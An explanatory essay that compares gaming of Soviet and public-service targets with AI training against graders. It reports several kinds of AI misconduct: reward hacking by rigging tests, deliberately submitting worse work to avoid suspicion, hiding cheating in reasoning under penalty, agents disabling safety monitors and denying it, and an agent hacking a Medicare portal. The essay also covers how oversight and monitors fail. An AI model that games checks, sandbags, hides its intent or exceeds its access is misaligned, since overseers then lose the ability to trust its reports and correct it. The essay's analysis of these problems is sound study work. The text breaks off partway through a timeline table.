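In the official records, this rise in absence appeared as more "machine problems" and more "exempt days", on which a nurse had permission to be elsewhere. Some of the machines looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall. Exempt days rose even though the number of official meetings did not. Only the nurses' supervisors could approve these days, and they usually did so for village work that nobody could verify. A false exemption kept the record in order, so the head of the district had no grounds to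 discipline anyone. A Soviet ministry had much the same effect when it lowered a failing factory's plan mid-year.

In the schools, Seva Mandir both collected the photographs and paid by formula, so no official had the power to excuse an absence. In the clinics it controlled only the measurement. The teachers also had yearly contracts and little political influence, whereas many of the nurses had permanent government jobs, so job security might explain the different results. But the experiment also monitored nurses on yearly contracts, at clinics with two nurses, and the improvement there lasted longer but had also vanished by the end. The supervisors' discretion therefore seems the better explanation, and J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India* reaches the same conclusion. (J-PAL is a research network that runs experiments on poverty.)

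Officials may ignore such data for reasons other than laziness. In the southern state of Karnataka, the government itself introduced technology to monitor attendance at rural health centres. Dhaliwal and Hanna, in *Deal with the Devil*, found that medical staff attendance rose by 15 percent and that 26 percent fewer babies had a low birth weight. Yet state officials, local administrators and elected bodies showed little interest in using the data to enforce the rules, because they feared conflict with staff. Their fear was partly justified, since staff at the monitored centres became less satisfied and new nurses and pharmacists were harder to hire. Dhaliwal and Hanna suggest that the government had been tolerating absence to compensate staff for low salaries and remote postings. If so, enforcing attendance would mean paying staff more or losing some of them.

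### Was it worth measuring?

Attendance was a good proxy for teaching in the schools. When a school was open, teachers with cameras were as likely to be teaching as those without, so more days of attendance meant more days of lessons. In the Udaipur clinics, nurses treated no more patients even in the months when they turned up, so attendance was a poor proxy for care. Visitors found an average of less than one patient at an open clinic. Many villagers mistrusted the nurses, and most people who needed care went to private practitioners or traditional healers.

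In the English health service, a reasonable proxy brought both real improvement and serious harm. From 2001 the government published star ratings for hospitals and ambulance services, based mainly on a few key targets such as waiting times. Managers whose organisations did badly were more likely to lose their jobs. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) call this system "targets and terror" and explicitly compare it with the Soviet one.

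By the official figures, England's star ratings were a great success. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent in spring 2004. The number waiting over nine months for admission to hospital fell from 175,000 in 1997 to 223 in 2004, according to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had similar health services but no star ratings. In March 2003, 10 to 22 percent of patients on their waiting lists had waited more than a year, compared with almost none in England.

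However, much of the data came from the organisations being rated, and nobody audited it systematically. For emergency departments, patient surveys provide an independent check. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96 percent of patients had spent less than four hours there, but only 77 percent of surveyed patients said they had. Two years earlier the survey figure had been 69 percent. Patients can misjudge how long they waited, but there is no obvious reason they would have done so more in one year than in the other. The improvement was therefore probably real but considerably smaller than the official figures suggested.

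Inspectors found several kinds of gaming. Ambulance services had to reach 75 percent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, and a third of the services had "corrected" some response times to just under eight minutes. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the target of seeing them within four hours of entering the building. One large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

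A tamper-proof clock in each ambulance would have prevented the corrected times. The eye patients' case was a particularly cruel example of the multitask problem. A similar safeguard would not have helped them, because the hospital could report its waiting times for new patients accurately.

Bevan has continued to defend some targets. LSE's *Improving public services* summarises his view that targets with sanctions can work when they accurately measure something important that people can't easily manipulate, and gives hospital waiting times and ambulance response times as examples. Waiting times are a fair example, but ambulance times are an odd one given what the inspectors found, and Public Finance treats the ambulance targets as a very good example of flawed targets.

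### How far do these results apply to a whole economy?

Each study covers one or two quantities that an instrument can record, such as dust, sulphur dioxide or the presence of a teacher, whereas the Soviet centre needed figures on millions of products. The researchers could also detect gaming only because they had a second source of data, and a satellite cannot provide one for qualities such as the durability of a sofa.

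People in these studies could often avoid the monitoring by going elsewhere. In Karnataka, some women responded to it by giving birth in larger public hospitals or private ones, which had no such system. Seva Mandir had a long queue of qualified applicants, so it did not have to worry much about teachers who disliked the cameras. If every workplace in a country introduced the same monitoring, nobody could avoid it by moving, and the effects on wages, recruitment or morale are hard to predict from 57 schools.

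Gaming may also move to figures that a study doesn't examine. *E vs G*, a 2025 conference paper on China's air monitoring network, investigates whether polluting firms manipulate their reported earnings. It starts from the expectation that local governments will watch these firms more closely once officials can no longer hide the pollution. In a planned economy, where an enterprise reports dozens of figures to the same ministry, there would be many more figures to check.

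Monitoring at the Udaipur clinics would have looked like a great success if the study had ended after six months. Greenstone and colleagues followed reported pollution for only a year after automation, and local officials may have found new ways to game the readings since then. Political conditions in China were also unusually favourable. The government automated its stations partly because the public had seen the embassy's readings and no longer trusted the official ones. Soviet leaders rarely faced such pressure from an outside source.

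None of these experiments tested whether measurement can reveal hidden capacity. Bevan and Hood provide a little evidence that such capacity exists. They cite a study that found clear ratchet effects in hospital cost targets in the 1990s, and observe that ambulance services aimed to reach the 75 percent target but not to exceed it. Accurate timing would not have shown whether the services could have done better.

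## What happens when AI systems are trained against more complete graders?

AI researchers can train copies of one system with different graders, keep everything else the same, and compare the results. This is very close to running the same Soviet factory twice under two different success indicators, which nobody could do. Researchers can also score the copies with a better grader that wasn't used in training, much as economists used satellites to check China's air quality readings.

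### How a system learns to pass tests without doing the task

Developers improve AI models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, and a grader scores each attempt. Based only on those scores, the training program adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts to repair a faulty program, and a set of automatic tests grades them. Seven attempts fail and score 0. The eighth scores 1 because it changes the code so that the tests pass, without fixing the fault. That score is above the average of one eighth, so training makes similar attempts more likely. The next program needs a different repair, but the same trick may work again. After thousands of tasks, the model may have received more reward from the trick than from any genuine method of repair.

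*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case that OpenAI found while training what was then its most advanced model. The model had to fix a small body of code, and it wrote in its reasoning that the tests checked only a certain function and that a genuine solution would be hard. It then made a function called "verify" always return "true", so the tests passed even though the program verified nothing.

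Two simpler tricks, stopping the tests early and skipping them, spread to nearly every task in the same training run. The cheating rate dropped quickly when the engineers noticed each trick and improved the grader by fixing the bug that allowed it.

More tests would have helped with some of the rarer tricks too. Where the tests covered the code poorly, the model sometimes wrote placeholders instead of working functions. In other cases it read the test files to find the expected answers, which developers can prevent by hiding the tests.

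But a test has to stay hidden to work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The model put code in its early submissions that revealed information about a hidden set of tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with that set-up. The paper also cites Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately handed in a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Soviet managers who faked their output showed similar restraint. We can't tell from these single episodes how much cheating the hidden tests prevented.

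### Pushing too hard on an imperfect grader

Many tasks, such as giving advice, can't be graded by running tests. Developers can instead show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a second model to predict their choices. This reward model serves as the grader.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a model is trained heavily against such a grader. This would have required a huge number of human judgements, so they used a "gold-standard" reward model instead of people to supply the preferences for training the graders and to score the results.

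At first both scores rose. Beyond a certain point the grader's score kept rising while the gold score fell, which the researchers called overoptimisation. This could also happen when they left the model unchanged and picked the highest-graded answer from a large batch, so this kind of gaming doesn't require a model to learn to cheat. If one answer in a thousand is bad but the grader badly overrates it, picking the highest-graded answer will select it.

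For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a simple curve:

gain in quality = *d* × (α − β ln *d*)

Here *d* measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point, and α and β depend on the grader. The gain in quality is largest when ln *d* = α/β − 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, quality peaks at a distance of 2.7, with a gain of 1.36, and returns to its starting level at 7.4. With a better grader, for which β is 0.4, quality peaks at a distance of 4.5, with a gain of 1.79, but still returns to its starting level at 12.2.

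Larger graders and more preference data delayed the fall. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how much extra data helps, although the effect of the grader's size was more regular. Their gold standard was also a model, so they measured how well small graders imitate a better one rather than how well those graders capture what people want.

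The problem persists when models are trained without a separate grader. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a model directly on preferences and found that the same curve fitted well. Correcting for answer length, which such training can inflate, did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

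### Rubrics with many criteria

A reward model gives one number for overall quality. To get a more detailed measure, researchers now often use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each question. Another AI model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the calculation is usually

score = weight of the criteria met ÷ weight of all the criteria

A rubric can fail because the grader applies it badly or because the rubric itself leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, designed experiments that separate these two causes. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, about 19,800 science questions. For each subject, they trained one copy with a weak grader and one with a strong grader. A panel of three leading models from different companies checked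 the results but did not influence the training.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share, by weight, of the grader's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. They also collected ratings of the answers' overall quality on a seven-point scale, without a rubric.

| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| **Medical:** agreement with the panel on single criteria | 83 percent | 92 percent |
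| New credits that the whole panel rejected | 39 percent, rising to 65 | 15 to 21 percent, no upward trend |
| Change in overall quality after training | −2.26 points | −0.95 points |
| **Science:** agreement with the panel on single criteria | 76 percent | 92 percent |
| New credits that the whole panel rejected | 63 percent, rising to 75 | 19 to 28 percent, no upward trend |
| Change in overall quality after training | −1.65 points | −0.31 points |

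The strong grader gave about a seventh as many wrong credits, a much larger improvement than its agreement with the panel would suggest. Training concentrates on whatever a grader gets wrong, so a modest initial difference in accuracy can grow into a large one. Both graders still made the same kinds of errors. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, read in claims that the answer never made, or accepted answers that were merely on the right topic.

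Still, overall quality fell in all four runs. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the original model's medical answers with those of the model trained with the strong grader. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent without them. Training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

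A likely reason is that about 90 percent of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9 percent to faults it should avoid. Suppose a rubric gives one point for each of nine facts and one point for saying nothing false. A short, correct answer with three of the facts scores 4 out of 10, while a long answer with six of the facts and two false statements scores 6. As training went on, the answers became much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives another example, in which a model can meet a criterion for advising the user to see a healthcare provider by adding the same disclaimer to every answer.

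The panel's judgments without a rubric can also be wrong, since its members are AI models that may dislike long answers more than a patient would. The extra false claims are harder to dismiss. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the models on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong grader kept improving. This is limited evidence in favor of the strong grader, because about three quarters of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics also goes to things an answer should contain. Each result also comes from a single training run, since the researchers lacked the resources to repeat them.

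The strong grader reduced both problems but solved neither. It cut the loss of quality by more than half in medicine and by about four fifths in science. But a grader that applied these rubrics perfectly would still have rewarded long answers with too many claims.

### Repairing the rubric

Several proposals from 2026 are meant to make rubrics harder to game. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the model doesn't always train against the same criteria. Like the random checks in incentive theory, this can't cover a criterion that nobody put in the rubric.

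*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the model's mistakes, so it could add a criterion for a fault that the original rubric missed. It also tests the grader by deleting content from an answer and checking whether the grader still gives credit for that content, which it sometimes does. Removing one such undeserved credit can move an answer's score from above average to below average, so that training discourages the answer instead of reinforcing it.

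Developers can also stop training before quality starts to fall, if they can tell when that is. The training score is no help, because under the weak graders it kept rising long after quality had peaked. Mahmoud and colleagues found a better signal by having the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measuring how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. When that likelihood stopped rising, training had usually stopped helping, and in every run the signal peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a grader so that they could see when the score diverged from real quality and test whether an AI agent could find that point from the training logs.

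### What happened when the grader read the reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives a grader much more to measure. In mathematics, the grader can score each step instead of only the final answer. In coding, it can check the reasoning for signs of a plan to cheat.

Reading a model's reasoning worked well as a way to detect cheating at OpenAI. Baker and colleagues had an older model, GPT-4o, monitor a more capable one during training. GPT-4o caught 60 percent of the cases of the two common tricks when it saw only the model's actions and final output, and 95 percent when it could also read the reasoning, with only slightly more false alarms. A weaker model could therefore supervise a stronger one, at least for tricks like these.

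A natural next step seems to be penalising the model whenever its reasoning shows an intention to cheat. Google accidentally did something like this in a small training run that was not part of any product. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that a penalty for taking shortcuts also covered the model's written reasoning. The details come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

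During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of the solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26 percent more common. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it had improved greatly. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

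Suppose there were 1,000 shortcuts at the start, of which the model mentioned 888 and left 112 unmentioned. If shortcuts became 26 percent more common, as the features that indicate them did, there would be 1,260 at the end, 459 of them unmentioned. The number of unmentioned shortcuts would have quadrupled, while the number mentioned would have fallen by only about a tenth, to 801. The large fall in the wording is therefore very weak evidence of how much the model's behaviour changed.

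The silent share changed during the run, so an observer could not have applied a fixed correction. Statisticians had the same problem with Soviet output reports.

In a similar Google run where the grader was no longer shown the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them, although this is only one pair of runs. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

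Baker and colleagues had tested such a penalty deliberately in 2025. They gave a less advanced model coding tasks on which it was easy to cheat. The model could edit the tests, although it was instructed not to. The researchers counted a solution as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. This gave them a measure of cheating that did not depend on the model's reasoning.

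Without a penalty, cheating rose steadily during training, and the model's reasoning nearly always revealed it. With the penalty, the model at first became more capable and cheated no more than the model without it. With further training, however, it learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still cheating at a significant rate.

Grading the reasoning helps at first, but a developer who relies on it would find it hard to tell when the gain had ended, since honest and disguised reasoning would both get good scores. Baker and colleagues recommend leaving the reasoning out of the score and accepting some loss of performance so that developers can still read the reasoning. They also worry that even using it only to find and repair bugs could cause problems. If engineers repair only the tricks that a monitor catches, training might gradually favour the ones it misses, though Baker and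 colleagues had seen no evidence of this.

Keeping the reasoning out of the score takes more care than it might seem. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic more than once let the chain of thought (CoT), a model's written reasoning, affect the score by accident. It argues that such accidents give a misleading picture of current models, because deliberate misbehaviour may look unintentional. It also notes that Anthropic relies little on this reasoning in its own risk assessments.

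A model's reasoning can also become misleading when no one penalises its content. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which models learned to cheat. The model's reasoning matched its behaviour in one run but not in the other, which included a common safeguard that penalises a model for drifting too far from its starting point. Perhaps the safeguard kept the reasoning sounding like the original model's while the behaviour changed, but two runs are not enough to be sure.

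### Does the model follow the task or the grader?

A model that cheats may have picked up a specific habit, such as skipping difficult tests, or it may have learned a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark and colleagues call the general strategy reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and an honest one behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

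In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separate the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. Then they measured

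grader gap = use of the style when the grader prefers it − use of the style when the leadership prefers it

The gap would be negative for a model that followed the leadership and positive for one that followed the grader. They made the same comparison between the grader and users, and between the grader and a fictional European law.

The models came from different stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. The gap in favour of the grader tended to grow during training. The gap stayed fairly flat when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the leadership, so the models were not just becoming more obedient to everybody.

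The researchers then tested something more serious than code style. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and the task then turned out to be impossible without that tool.

| | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 percent | 24 percent | 16 points |
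| Late in training | 87 percent | 9 percent | 78 points |

The late model's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader would reward. This can be read as encouraging, because a model so responsive to its grader would be honest if the grader really rewarded honesty. The late model also had the lowest rate of broken promises among the four results. But it would have little reason to be honest when it thought nobody was grading or the grader could not detect dishonesty.

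The method passed two reasonable checks. The researchers trained three models, each to please a particular party, and the method correctly identified that party on short coding tasks. Another model, which Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests, had a grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the version without that training. The gap changed much less for a second cheating model.

This is limited evidence about models in use, because the o3 models were not the released version and the experiments covered mainly coding. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that some other difference between the sets of documents affected the results. The trend still matters for anyone hoping to solve the problem with better graders. In Wang and Huang's theory, measurement matters most when a system cares about the score rather than the task, and here training itself seems to have pushed the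 model toward caring about the score. A more accurate grader would reward such a model for behaving well, but would give it the same score as an honest model.

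## Could AI overseers that measure everything close the gap?

Many AI systems work as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools and little human help. Developers increasingly use other AI systems to watch them. Such AI overseers could also check companies and public bodies, and they would have far more time to do so than Soviet inspectors had.

### An inspector for every action

An AI agent works on a computer, so its developer can record every command it runs and every file it opens, but people can't read all of those records. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites the legal scholar Noam Kolt, who argues that capable agents will act too fast and on too large a scale for human monitoring to be enough on its own.

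An AI overseer could read the whole record and apply the same standard throughout. If the work increased, its owner could run more copies. The Soviet party's control commission took up only about a tenth of the petitions it received each year. An AI overseer could have read every petition and compared it with the enterprise's deliveries, stocks and debts.

OpenAI already monitors its own agents in this way. According to Tarre's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the company used its GPT-5.4 Thinking model to review the agents' tool use and reasoning after each session and pass suspicious cases to people. By October the system had several layers, listed in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026): probes (small detectors that read a model's internal activity), then an AI reviewer, an investigating agent, and finally human staff.

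Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that the solution to the risks of longer-running agents "lies in careful measurement and monitoring". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* and objects that a company which keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August that the company had moved a lot of computing power to new monitoring systems.

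The overseer doesn't have to be as capable as the agent, because checking work is often easier than doing it. In OpenAI's training experiments, for example, GPT-4o caught most of a stronger model's cheating when it could read that model's reasoning. Tasks that are easy to do but hard to check are more difficult to oversee.

### What happens when the agent outgrows the overseer?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones that are trying to defeat them. They had models play four games against each other and gave them Elo ratings, like those of chess players. The ratings predict how often the overseer wins:

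chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))

The gap is the opponent's rating minus the overseer's. An overseer wins half its games against an equally rated opponent and about 9 percent when it is 400 points behind.

A developer could try to keep the gap small by working in stages. A trusted weak model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises one that is stronger still. In one case that Engels and colleagues plot, the strongest system is 500 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability and 300 points ahead at the game itself. Their formula gives these results:

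| Number of stages | Chance of success at each stage | Chance that every stage succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 percent | 15 percent |
| 2 | 43 percent | 18 percent |
| 3 | 55 percent | 16 percent |

Smaller steps make each contest easier for the overseer, but the whole plan fails if any stage fails. The best plan here has two stages and still fails more than 80 percent of the time. Oversight works much better when the task favours the overseer. If the two systems were equally good at the game, despite the same 500-point gap in general ability, a three-stage plan would succeed 66 percent of the time.

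Engels and colleagues tested four games and estimated the chance of success in each when the final system is 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which side of an argument is correct | 51.7 percent |
| Mafia | With other players, identify the one who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5 percent |
| Backdoor Code | Find a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0 percent |
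| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4 percent |

The debate result may be less impressive than it looks, since a judge choosing between two answers would be right half the time by guessing. The code result may be too pessimistic. Even the strongest models tested got little more than half of their backdoors past the weakest overseers, so the 10 percent figure seems to depend on extending the trend to untested systems. Stronger models also did better mainly because more of their sabotaged programs worked. Among working backdoors, those written by stronger models were no harder to detect.

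The study shows that a developer can't assume a chain of overseers will keep up with stronger systems, and that whether it does depends heavily on the task. The results don't mean that overseers miss 90 percent of ordinary misconduct, because all of the opponents had instructions to defeat the overseer. Pretending to escape in a story is also very different from escaping, and the backdoors were simpler than real attacks, which can be spread over many files.

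Adding people may not help much. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that simple methods for helping people judge an AI system's answers gave no overall advantage, and argues that the advantage people had in earlier studies shrinks as models improve.

### Overseers that make the same mistakes

A second overseer helps most when it notices what the first one misses. Suppose each overseer misses a share *p* of all faults, and the correlation between their misses is *r*. Then

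share that both miss = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

If two overseers each miss 10 percent of faults and their misses are unrelated, 1 percent of faults get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.2, the figure rises to 2.8 percent. At a correlation of 0.77 it is 7.9 percent, so the second overseer adds very little.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for people. The comparison is rough because the human range comes from other research, and any two forecasters who think an event unlikely will be wrong in the same direction if it happens. Forecasting errors may also poorly predict what the same models would miss in an agent's work. But *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models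 make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for their greater accuracy. A developer who buys an overseer from a different company may therefore get less independence than expected.

In the Ovruch potato fraud, the buyer's and seller's records matched because officials had arranged it. Two AI systems can make matching errors without colluding, because they learned from similar data.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes how this can happen when one model writes a program and another reviews it. If the reviewer has only the code, it can check whether the code is internally consistent but not whether it does what the customer wanted. A written specification gives the reviewer something to compare the code with.

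*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) bases a system of oversight on this idea. People would approve short, stable statements of what the software must do, and machines would check every change against them. This uses limited human attention sensibly, since there would be far fewer statements than changes. But a statement short enough for people to check will leave things out, and an agent trained to satisfy it can neglect those things, as Soviet factories neglected whatever their plans omitted.

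AI agents can also interfere with their overseers. Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, reports that OpenAI agents disabled safety monitoring during routine coding tasks, and that one of them denied it. Nobody yet knows why. *Law at the Speed of AI* adds that AI monitors face the same risks as the agents they watch, and that finding a problem does not by itself prevent it.

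### Getting what we can measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning would make people much better at getting what they can measure, and that this could lead to a slow catastrophe. It is easier to train a system to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, because the number of reports gives quick feedback. It is also easier to train a system to persuade people than to help them find out what is true.

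At first, people would notice when a measure had gone wrong and replace it. Christiano expected this to become too difficult as the systems grew more complicated, so people would automate the corrections. An automated corrector, such as an AI overseer, would then need a measurable goal of its own. If its developers reward it for reducing the number of recorded incidents, it can succeed by leaving incidents out of the record instead of preventing them.

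This is a warning about what may happen if nobody solves the problem. Christiano wrote in the comments under *What failure looks like* that he thought people would most likely avoid catastrophe. Another researcher, Carl Shulman, doubted that the slow decline would last, because people with fairly trustworthy AI systems would use them to undo the damage and build better ones. His argument depends on people being able to tell which systems are trustworthy.

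### More cameras on the diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, asks what to do when the measurements themselves might be false. Its example is a diamond in a vault full of cameras. One AI model predicts what the cameras will show, and a planning program picks actions that should lead to good pictures. Some of those actions protect the diamond, but others let a thief take it and put a photograph of it in front of the lens. The pictures look the same in both cases, but the model may contain information about the photograph because it used that information to predict the picture.

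Training the model to answer correctly when asked whether the diamond is still there doesn't ensure that it reports what it knows, because the people grading its answers rely on the cameras. A model can get good grades by answering honestly or by working out what a person watching the cameras would believe. The researchers call the second kind of model a human simulator. The two kinds give different answers only when the cameras fool people, and in those cases the human simulator gets the better grade.

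More sensors make fooling people harder. A developer could install extra ones and leave them out of the model's training, so that the planner has no reason to fake their readings. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* argues that this would probably catch tampering by the planner, because faking extra readings uses resources that it could put into faking the readings used in training. Much like this planner, the Ovruch officials falsified the potato records but not the farms' bank balances, which were not part of the delivery plan. An outside thief who wants to deceive the owner is more dangerous, because he has a reason to fake every sensor.

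However, extra sensors don't remove the human simulator. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* points out that a capable model could locate the extra sensors, predict their readings too, and report what a person would conclude from all the sensors.

An overseer could also run experiments, such as X-raying the vault. It might then treat a room as more suspicious the fewer steps it takes to produce evidence of tampering, since exposing real tampering should take fewer steps than fabricating the evidence. The following example, adapted from one by the Alignment Research Center, shows how this can go wrong.

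| State of the room | Steps spent on tampering | Steps needed to produce evidence of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 200, by staging it |
| Simple fake | 200 | 10 |
| Elaborate fake | 3,100 | 300 |

The test catches the simple fake but rates the elaborate one as less suspicious than the honest room.

These counterexamples show only that a method can fail. *Prizes for ELK proposals* states that the problem is unsolved in the worst case and that such cases may never come up in practice. Christiano thought that most ways of corrupting sensors would leave earlier signs that a weaker AI system could recognise, and he expected this protection to last until quite late. Developers can also make sensor readings harder to fake, for example by putting a tag inside the diamond that must respond correctly to coded challenges. More sensors may therefore work well for some time, but at some point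 people may be unable to tell from the readings whether the sensors still work.

### How does an AI system differ from a Soviet director?

A developer has much more power over an AI system than a ministry had over a director, but training gives the system far more chances to learn how to game its measures.

| | Soviet director | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Mostly came from the director's own staff | Developer can log every action |
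| Repeating the work | Impossible to run the same year twice | Developer can rerun a task under altered conditions |
| Looking inside | Investigators could only ask questions | Probes can read internal activity, though not perfectly |
| Protection from above | Officials often shared an interest in the false report | No patron of its own, but its developer may want it to look good |
| Practice at gaming | About 360 monthly reports in 30 years | Up to billions of training runs |
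| Recognising an inspection | Usually easy | Sometimes possible |

AI oversight has its clearest advantage over Soviet planning in detecting false reports. If an agent says it ran a test, the overseer can check the log, whereas Moscow usually had to rely on the factory's report. Two agents could agree on a false story, but they would also have to produce matching records on computers the developer controls. This advantage depends on the developer being able to prevent agents from interfering with the log or the overseer, which OpenAI's agents showed is not guaranteed.

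**Neglect of what isn't measured** is probably harder to prevent in an AI system than in a Soviet director. Suppose a trick works against the grader but turns up in only one attempt in a million. A director who tried methods at random would have about one chance in 2,800 of finding it in 360 monthly reports. An AI system would find it about a thousand times in a billion training runs, and each success would make the system more likely to use it again. Directors did not search at random, and they could copy their colleagues, but a gap in a grader is still likely to be found much sooner than a gap in a Soviet plan. An AI overseer can check thousands of extra qualities, but only if somebody has thought of them or it can recognise them without a list.

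AI developers can test for hidden capacity in ways that Soviet planners could not. If a model solves 60 tasks out of 100, they can give it the same tasks again and change what it believes about the consequences of a high score. If it then solves 80, it was holding back. They can also train it briefly on similar tasks and see whether its score rises faster than learning could plausibly explain. Ordinary training rewards a model's best work immediately, so the model usually has less reason to hold back than a Soviet director who expected a harder target the next year.

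But a model that recognises every version of the test can score 60 each time. In the Claude Mythos episode, a model deliberately submitted a worse solution to avoid suspicion, which suggests this is a practical concern. On balance, the difference still favours the developer, who can keep trying new conditions with little effort.

The lack of a patron helps with all three kinds of gaming, as long as the developer wants to know the truth. A company about to release a profitable model may prefer not to check closely. Its government then has much the same problem as Moscow had with Soviet factories.

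### When the enterprise is an AI company

Several American states now require AI companies to report on themselves. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires a framework but allows only 72 hours for incident reports (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois has gone further and is the first state to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

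A framework lets the public see what a company has promised. Under California's SB 53, the state can fine a company that breaks its own framework, which gives the company a reason to keep its promises but also a reason to promise little. The Soviet bonus rule of 1971 addressed this problem by paying directors more for naming a higher target. The California law offers no such reward, so any pressure to promise more has to come from customers, employees or the public.

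Companies have asked for some of these rules. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports common transparency rules, testing by public institutions before release, and independent assessments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any training run that uses reinforcement learning on the most advanced models. That would give regulators more to read, but developers would still be reporting on their own work.

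### A breach that took 83 days to report

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it hacked the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The breach happened during training. The model was an internal one without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

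| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
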